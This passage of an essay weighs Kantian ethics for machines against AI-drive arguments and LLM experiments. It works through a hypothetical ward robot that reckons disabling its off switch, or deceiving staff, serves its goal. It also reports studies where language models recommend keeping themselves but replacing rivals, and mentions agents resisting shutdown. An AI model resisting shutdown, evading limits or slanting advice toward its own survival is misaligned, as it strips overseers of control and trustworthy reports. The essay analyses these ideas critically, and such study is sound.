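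The proof about helping produces a duty with a selfish purpose. Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Karli may not refuse everyone help in order to have leisure, so by this definition she must help someone *in order to have leisure*. Kant thinks she ought to help whether or not it gets her any leisure. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that the tests alone would make no maxim obligatory, and disputes the view that when a maxim fails, we have a duty to adopt its opposite. On that argument, Karli has to give up her maxim of refusing help, but the test does not determine which maxim she should adopt instead.

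An engineer could try to solve this by making obedience to the moral law one of the machine's purposes, but we would still have to ask why the machine has that purpose, since people can aim to obey the law for the sake of a reward. Suppose a trading program looks for profitable deals and discards any whose maxim fails the test. We can read its code, so we need not worry that it has a secret impulse of self-love. But it discards those deals because an engineer made it do so, and she may only have wanted to avoid lawsuits.

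This need not matter to people who only want machines to respect others' rights. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) argues that engineers should program Kant's duties of right, or justice, and leave out his duties of virtue. For Kant, an action is rightful if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, whatever the agent's motive. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* proposes a logic that exposes conflicts between legal duties so that people can resolve them by qualifying the duties. Kant thought that even intelligent devils could live under good laws because the laws would govern only their conduct, and machines might do so for the same reason.

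### Kantian conduct without a Kantian agent

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, thinks machines can follow Kant's ethics without being moral agents. A child may tell the truth because her parents do, before she understands why she should. Her action is right, though she is not yet a moral agent in Kant's sense. Talbot and colleagues had argued that machines cannot have duties because they are not moral agents. Sanwoolu agrees that we should not praise or blame machines, but says we can still constrain what they do by having them simulate Kant's test.

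This seems reasonable as a proposal about conduct, but the machine then has to find the right maxim to test. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that Kant's test does not show people which features of a situation matter. Causing pain is usually wrong, but it may be permissible as a legal punishment, unless the court convicted an innocent person. Sanwoolu answers that people use practical judgment to revise their maxims as they notice such facts. For example, someone forced to promise Toby 5,000 dollars may replace "I will always keep my promises" with a maxim that makes an exception for promises made under duress. Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do something equivalent because they weigh each word in relation to the others.

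Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini, a language model, to apply the categorical imperative to Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first response gave Harry's maxim as using such an oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and its verdict was that he had acted unethically. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini generated two possibilities, that Harry was using whatever appliances he had or that he could not afford a better oven. According to its output, the maxim about available appliances would probably fail, and the one about cost was "trickier".

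The example shows that Gemini can produce several plausible maxims, but not that it can identify Harry's. Gemini also misapplied the test. If everyone baked in inefficient ovens, they would still get their bread, so Harry's maxim does not defeat its own purpose on the practical reading. Gemini's objection was based on the damage universal waste would do, which is closer to how Levine's participants judged the fisherman with the new hook.

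### Freedom and moral feeling

Sanwoolu argues that machines are not Kantian agents because they cannot depart from what their programs and data cause them to do, and cannot give themselves a moral law. Kant makes a similar point in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He says that if we were free only in the sense that our own thoughts and desires caused our actions, we would be no freer than a turnspit, which also moves by itself once wound up (5:97). He then imagines a thinking automaton that is conscious of acting spontaneously but wrongly takes this for freedom (5:101).

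Having causes cannot by itself disqualify a machine, however, because Kant believes that human actions have natural causes too. He thinks people are different because they must regard themselves as free and are aware of the moral law. A computer that searches for a contradiction in Karli's maxim does not have to regard itself as anything. It is much harder to say what would show that some other machine must regard itself as free, since Kant holds that nobody can observe freedom even in another human being.

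Dieter Schönecker argued in 2022 that practical reason cannot be artificial because it depends on moral feeling, which computers lack. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a human being with no capacity for moral feeling would be morally dead (6:400). Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, writing in the same volume as Schönecker, also denied that robots are moral agents in Kant's sense. The argument from feeling is strongest if McCarty is right that respect helps move people to act. If Reath is right that respect is only an effect on people's inclinations, a being without inclinations might not need it.

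### Why a lack of temptation is not holiness

Like a machine, a holy will has no inclinations, so a well-designed machine might seem closer to a holy will than to a human being. Powers comes close to saying this in a 2009 essay, which Chakraborty and Bhuyan quote. He says that a Kantian machine would not need regret or acts of conscience, and "would not suffer from the weakness of the will", because its programmers would have made it always act on its moral categories.

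But a holy will, besides having no temptations, wills what is right because its own reason recognises it as right. Removing every motive that might compete with the moral law does not supply the motive of acting on it. A pocket calculator, for example, is never tempted to overcharge a child, but no one thinks that the moral law moves it.

If someone altered Powers's machine to act only on maxims that *fail* the test, it would make false promises as steadily as it once kept its word. Its earlier steadiness was therefore no sign that the law moved it. A defender might reply that parents can also raise a child to lie, yet we don't conclude that honest people are only following their upbringing. But Kant thinks a person can ask whether what his parents taught him is right, and reject it if it is not. If the machine could recognize that its new rule had no authority and refuse to follow it, that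 would be some evidence that it was responding to more than its instructions. Olson's logic could not supply this evidence, because it takes Kant's principle as an axiom.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan argue that a machine cannot have a will in Kant's sense because it has never gone through the conflict between inclination and the law. They cite Tonkens, who thought that only beings who can violate the moral law are moral agents. This makes temptation too important, since Kant does not think less of a holy will, which never goes through that conflict. Temptation explains why the law is a command for human beings and why they can act from *duty*, but it does not explain how the law can be anyone's reason for acting. Chakraborty and Bhuyan's better argument is that machines lack the practical reason through which respect for the law could move them.

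Many useful machines would also have goals that compete with the moral law. The trading program looks for profit, and its engineer has to make sure the test takes priority when the two conflict. This makes the program more like Kant's good person, who wants to be happy but puts the moral law first, than a holy will. Kant holds the person responsible for his priorities because he could have reversed them, whereas the engineer is responsible for the program's priorities. If she has made a mistake, the program may find profitable deals that the test should have ruled out.

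## Self-regarding aims in artificial agents, 2008–2026

An engineer who cannot give a machine the motive of duty might still try to keep self-interest out of its goals. A machine has no innate hunger or fear, only the goals that its makers or its training give it. Some writers on AI argue that a powerful machine with almost any goals would still protect itself and gather resources.

### What makes a machine's objective self-indexed

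Suppose two identical robots work on Anna and Ben's ward, one beside each bed. Each keeps a total of "reward", which goes up when its own patient gets medicine. Engineers could give both robots the same objective, "maximize the reward this system receives". Like "himself" in "each patient should take it for himself", "this system" refers to a different individual in each case, so each robot would try to get the one dose for its own patient.

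The robots share one aim under the objective "bring it about that the sicker patient gets the dose", and that aim is met whichever robot delivers the vial. Each robot still has to identify which arm it controls, but only to work out what it can do.

A robot that pursues its own reward and one that pursues an outcome in the world can behave the same way for years. If engineers reward a robot whenever the sicker patient gets the dose, a robot that pursues reward will look after the sicker patient. The difference may show only when the robot finds a way to change its reward total directly. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make this register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number itself. This shortcut would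 not work if its goal were about what happens in the world.

Suppose a robot's goal was to raise the total in the register of Ben's robot, which it identified by serial number. This goal would not be self-indexed, just as "give it to Anna" contains no "me", but the robot could still cheat by altering the number. The trouble with the register therefore does not come from the word "this". Engineers have to avoid two separate mistakes: giving the robot a goal about itself, and giving it a goal about a record of success instead of success.

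### Reasons to stay switched on

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He thought sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A chess-playing robot, in his example, would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument about survival to the claim that an agent that aims to play good chess, and will play none once switched off, should try to stay on.

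As Omohundro words it, this goal is self-indexed because it concerns the chess the robot itself plays. If the goal were instead for good chess to exist, no matter who played it, the robot could let people turn it off as long as equally good players carried on. Rewording the goal may therefore seem to solve the problem.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent is still around. Such an agent has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

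Suppose a ward robot's only goal is for the sicker patient to get the dose on as many nights as possible. Ten nights remain. The robot correctly identifies the sicker patient nine times in ten, while the porter who would replace it does so seven times in ten.

1. If the robot stays on, it can expect 9 good nights.
2. If the hospital turns it off, it can expect 7.
3. If it spends a whole night disabling its off switch, and nobody gets a dose that night, it can expect 9 × 0.9, or 8.1.

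The robot therefore achieves more of its goal by disabling the switch, although neither the goal nor the calculation assigns any value to its own existence. In general, let *n* be the number of nights left, *k* the number the robot loses by resisting, and *a* and *b* the success rates of the robot and its replacement. Resisting achieves more of the goal when (*n* − *k*)*a* is greater than *nb*. If resisting takes one night, the robot must be about 11 per cent better than its replacement when ten nights remain, but only about 1 per cent better when a hundred remain. The more nights its goal covers, the smaller the advantage it needs to have a reason to resist.

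Removing the self-indexed objective makes some difference. If the hospital offers a new robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the old one can expect 9.5 good nights by letting the hospital turn it off and only 9 by staying on. A robot with the goal "that *I* give the dose to the sicker patient" would expect nothing from being replaced, and would have reason to resist even a much better robot. The neutral robot has reason to survive only if it is more useful than its replacement would be. But it relies on its own estimate of how useful each would be, and if it overrates itself, it will resist a better successor in the belief that this helps the patients.

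Bostrom adds that survival may matter less to software than to people. If the robot can copy its program onto another machine, it need not protect the one it runs on. It has a stronger reason to protect its goal, because a future version that served the oldest patient instead of the sickest would no longer do what the present version aims at. Bostrom dislikes calling such reasons "drives", since most people have a reason to fill in their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The neutral robot protects itself for the sake of something else, like the man with gout who looks after his health only because he thinks he ought to.

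Resources are useful for almost any goal too. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if doing so had no downside. He allows that an agent with powerful rivals, or with no easy way of acquiring resources, might not do this. The ward robot could take electricity from the ward next door, since its goal does not cover the patients there. Engineers could prevent this by giving it a goal that covers every patient in the hospital, because harm to the patients next door would then count against taking the electricity. The robot would still have a reason to disable the switch, since it would still expect more patients to get the right treatment if it stayed on.

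### Would a limit on means block the argument?

The argument moves from an end to the means of achieving it, on the assumption that nothing rules out those means. A Utrecht University blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), identifies this assumption, describing the argument as one in which a system's goals always justify the means. Kant rejected the assumption for human beings because he thought the moral law sometimes requires them to give up an end.

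The ward robot's maxim might be "when the staff try to switch me off, I will disable the switch to keep helping the sicker patient". If every useful machine did this, hospitals would presumably stop installing machines they could not switch off, and the robot would not be there to help anyone. The maxim would then defeat its own purpose, much as the lying promise does. As in Olson's proofs, the result depends largely on a factual assumption, here that hospitals would stop installing such machines. Hospitals short of nurses might install them anyway, and the maxim would then pass.

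A rule that forbids the robot to disable its off switch does not remove its reason to survive. The robot would still serve its goal better by staying on, so it would have reason to look for permissible ways to do so, such as showing the staff its record. That seems harmless if the staff can ignore it. Kant's ethics might add another reason to survive if the robot counted as a rational being, because he held that rational beings have a duty to preserve themselves. But this duty does not excuse every means. Kant thought a man should let his sovereign execute him rather than give false testimony, so the robot should let the staff switch it off rather than lie to them.

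Engineers also have to decide how to word the limit. A robot told to minimize deception in the hospital may deceive one nurse to stay on if it expects to prevent ten lies later. "Do not deceive anyone" rules this out because it applies to the robot's own actions. Like Kant's duties, the rule refers to the agent without giving the agent's interests extra weight. An engineer who tried to make the robot selfless by deleting every reference to it from its instructions would also delete this protection.

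Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification would hold, because an intelligent system will treat them as problems to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a second system to make the changes. This is a good objection to a list of forbidden acts but a weaker one to a test of maxims, since building a proxy to make a forbidden change has the same purpose as making the change oneself.

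The test must also rank above the goal. Otherwise, the robot has a reason to remove the test whenever it gets in the way. If the test ranks first and also forbids the robot to remove it for the sake of the goal, the robot's usefulness to patients is no longer a sufficient reason to remove it. Kant likewise thought that good and bad people have the same incentives but rank them differently. Omohundro could accept this, because he claims only that the drives appear when nobody counteracts them. He and the Kantian would still disagree about how hard it is to write a rule that a very capable machine could not get around.

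### Intelligence and full rationality

Engineers would not have to build in this ranking if a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at it by itself. Kant's view might seem to imply that it would, since he held that the moral law would move a fully rational being. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, seems to conflict with this. A system far more intelligent than any human being might value nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. That goal is not self-indexed, but it leaves out everyone's welfare, and such a system might destroy the human race if it expected to calculate more decimals that way.

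The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. His thesis could still be true if a brilliant planner can lack the faculty needed to understand those facts, or if it has other desires strong enough to override the motivation.

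Kant seems to have held something close to the orthogonality thesis, if intelligence means what Bostrom says it means. He thought the poisoner's directions were as good, as directions, as the physician's, and that a nation of devils could design a state if they were intelligent.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is not hopelessly complicated and does not refer to their own intelligence. He deliberately avoids the debate over moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks, because he wants to know what motivations people could build into a machine. He also observes that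 philosophers cannot agree on what moral realism means and that no experiment can currently settle the matter.

A. Kornai, one of Armstrong's opponents, starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Like Korsgaard, Gewirth tries to derive morality from agency. Armstrong replies that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient system could ever have. They must also believe that no training or evolution could produce an efficient system with that goal, and that a human society would fail to design one even if it spent a million years trying. Anyone who claims that all machines far more intelligent than people would converge on the same goals must accept that builders who knew about this and tried to prevent it would fail as well.

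Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what different actions would lead to. Anyone with an oracle could connect it to a simpler machine with any goal he chose. The simpler machine would use the oracle to find the action that best served its goal and then take that action, so the combined system would pursue the goal very intelligently. Hume's knave, for example, could use an oracle to find out which thefts were safe.

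This is a strong argument against people who expect intelligence alone to make machines good. It does not refute Kant, who can say that the knave's machine is an excellent planner without being fully rational. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. So if one part of a machine threatens to erase the rest unless the whole machine pursues some goal, he says that the whole machine has that goal. Kant would ask what ultimately makes the threatened part cooperate, and the answer is its own survival. Armstrong's definition is enough to predict what the machine will do, but it leaves out this determining ground.

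A Kantian who expects very capable machines to be moral therefore has to show both that reason requires morality and that nobody could build a powerful planner that lacked this kind of reason. Kant's derivation was meant to establish the first, but he gives no argument for the second. Even if Gewirth could show that an immoral agent contradicts itself, the agent might still plan well. Conversely, anyone who wants to use the orthogonality thesis against Kant has to show that the system calculating pi overlooks no reason to do anything else, which neither Bostrom nor Armstrong tries to do.

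### Language models with a lake to share

The most widely used AI systems are language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Nobody can inspect a language model and read its objective directly, as an engineer could with the ward robot. Researchers have to infer a model's objectives, if it has any, from the reasons it gives when asked or from what it does in a game.

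Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a game called GovSim, in which five agents run by the same language model share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch 10 tons each per month, or 50 tons in total, indefinitely.

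Most of the 15 models did badly. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs, and several models never got past the first month. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory with the sustainable limit and a warning that there would be less next month if everyone took more. They called this universalization, after the moral test that Levine's team had studied with John's fishing hook. Among models that had room to improve, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

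This behaviour is weak evidence that the agents were universalizing. John knew that nobody else would use the hook, so his judges had to imagine a world in which everyone felt free to use it. The GovSim agents knew that everyone would be fishing, and the added sentence helped them forecast what would really happen. Such a forecast helps an agent decide what is prudent, which Kant distinguished from what is moral. Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent has to leave some fish to do well in the long run.

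A later replication makes it more likely that the sentence worked by supplying information. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishing game three times for most models. The small model GPT-4o-mini ruined the lake in the first month without the sentence and lasted all 12 months with it. GPT-4o lasted 12 months either way, but it fished too cautiously without the sentence, and its average catch per agent rose from 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120, with it. Knowledge of the limit explains the larger catch much better than a reminder to consider others would.

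Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game, so that the agents shared a house and had to clear out accumulating rubbish. The mathematics was the same, but GPT-4o-mini now lasted all 12 months without the extra sentence. If it had been pursuing a settled objective, selfish or otherwise, the change of story should not have mattered so much.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim without the discussion and universalization sentence that helped Piatti's agents, and it instructs each agent to maximize its own long-run harvest. An agent that spares the fish under these instructions is doing what a prudent, selfish agent would do.

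An agent's apparent sacrifice for a group may not show that it has set aside its own interests. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's model Claude were told that they shared a limited stock. They coordinated to take very little and went bankrupt. But the program granted every request in full, the stock could not run out, and no agent's actions affected another. *Same Method, Different Task* takes this to suggest that the agents followed the story in their instructions rather than the program's payoffs, but does not treat it as a test of that. A generous person who believed the story would also have gone bankrupt, so the result is compatible with real self-sacrifice. It is also what we would expect from a model that continues a familiar story about sharing.

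### Training a model to be *homo moralis*

Another approach is to choose the objective first and train a model on it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4o the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people in Tilburg. They then trained two new versions of the model, writing for each 400 examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma with a worked solution. The solutions for the "rational" version maximized the player's own payoff, while those for the "moral" version followed Alger and Weibull's formula for *homo moralis* with a degree of morality, κ, of 0.5.

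The table shows how often each kind of player cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, and the κ that best fitted its choices in all the games.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Tilburg | 30% | 31% | 6% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0.05 |
| "Rational" version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 |
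| "Moral" version | 98% | 89% | 6% | 0.41 |

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated about three times as often as people did but had a lower κ. Its choices barely changed with the payoffs, so Lu and colleagues suspect it followed a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Prompts describing it as selfish or Kantian did not make it respond consistently to the payoffs. Its high rate of cooperation was therefore not a sign of Kantian concern.

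The moral version learned something about payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation brings each player 45 points, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. If both players cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, each gets 50 on average, which is more than 45. *Homo moralis* should therefore defect when moving second. The moral version cooperated 32 per cent of the time in this game, compared with 100 per cent in the other five dilemmas.

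However, neither version fully learned its formula. The rational version always cooperated when it moved first, even though in one game its own stated expectations implied about 32 points for cooperating and about 52 for defecting. Its estimated κ should have fallen to zero but was higher after training than before.

Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices for two competing firms. They report that, when the instructions stressed competition, the moral version charged well below the Nash price, the level at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone. *Homo moralis* should charge above that level, because both firms earn more if both raise their prices slightly above it, and *homo moralis* gives weight to what she would earn if her rival copied her. Alger and Weibull's formula ignores the customers, so a firm that followed it would overcharge them. The moral version may have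 picked up a more ordinary idea of decency from its training, or just a habit of choosing low prices.

These experiments show that a few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour in situations the examples did not cover. They do not show that the model now has the utility function as its objective, and Lu and colleagues say that their estimates summarize behaviour without revealing the model's true preferences. Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. The rational version was less willing to buy such a car if its own family would be riding in it, while the moral version's answer stayed the same. Neither version has a family, so these answers are better evidence of what the models had learned to say than of their preferences.

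Lu and colleagues also tested two small "reasoning" models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Without special training, these models accepted offers in the ultimatum game but otherwise almost never cooperated, much like *homo oeconomicus*. But their instructions described points they would earn for themselves, so they may have worked out the best answer to the problem as set without any further interest in the points.

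### Incumbents and successors

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's advice changes when its own replacement is at stake. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organization must decide whether to replace one AI system with another whose average score is up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model considered every scenario twice, first as the current system and then as the proposed successor, with the same scores both times.

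A model that thinks a small improvement does not justify replacing a system should say so whether it is cast as the current system or as the successor. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when cast as that system, but replacing it when cast as the successor. Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. They did not simply rise or fall with ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20 per cent, and the newer, more capable GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61 per cent.

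A model's reasons in either answer would have looked respectable to anyone who saw only that answer. As the current system, models raised switching costs and operational risks that the scenario did not mention. As the successor, they dismissed such costs and called the same small improvement a critical advantage. Models reversed themselves most often when the improvement was below 2 points and there was more room for argument. Anna does something similar when she praises the nurse's rule until the charts go against her.

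More reasoning made the models more consistent. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 70 per cent when it was set to reason briefly and 38 per cent when it was set to reason at length. This fits with the uncooperative behaviour of o3-mini and o4-mini, because in both experiments the models that reasoned more followed the numbers they were given more closely. Those numbers were the player's own points in the games and the two systems' scores in the upgrade scenarios.

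Migliarini and colleagues present their results as a sign of the instrumental self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the results do not fit that argument very well. A system that aimed only at performance, like the neutral ward robot, would have reason to give way to a better successor, and it would weigh the switching costs equally in either role. A self-indexed objective, on which the model favours whichever system it is, would better explain the reversals. Bostrom's argument could also explain them if the model assumed that the other system had different goals. Migliarini and colleagues did find fewer reversals when they described the successor as a continuation of the model.

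A simpler explanation is that the models were playing the parts they were given. A lawyer who changes sides also changes his mind about which costs matter, and he need not care who wins. No model would lose its place because of its answer, so the scenarios test recommendations and the reasons given for them, not what a model would do to survive. Other researchers have reported that AI agents sometimes resist shutdown, though critics think conflicting instructions may explain at least one such result.

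Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate also has more than one possible explanation. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training taught it to separate its decision from its assigned role. A model would score close to zero if it cared only about performance, but also if it had learned to give the same answer to the same figures.
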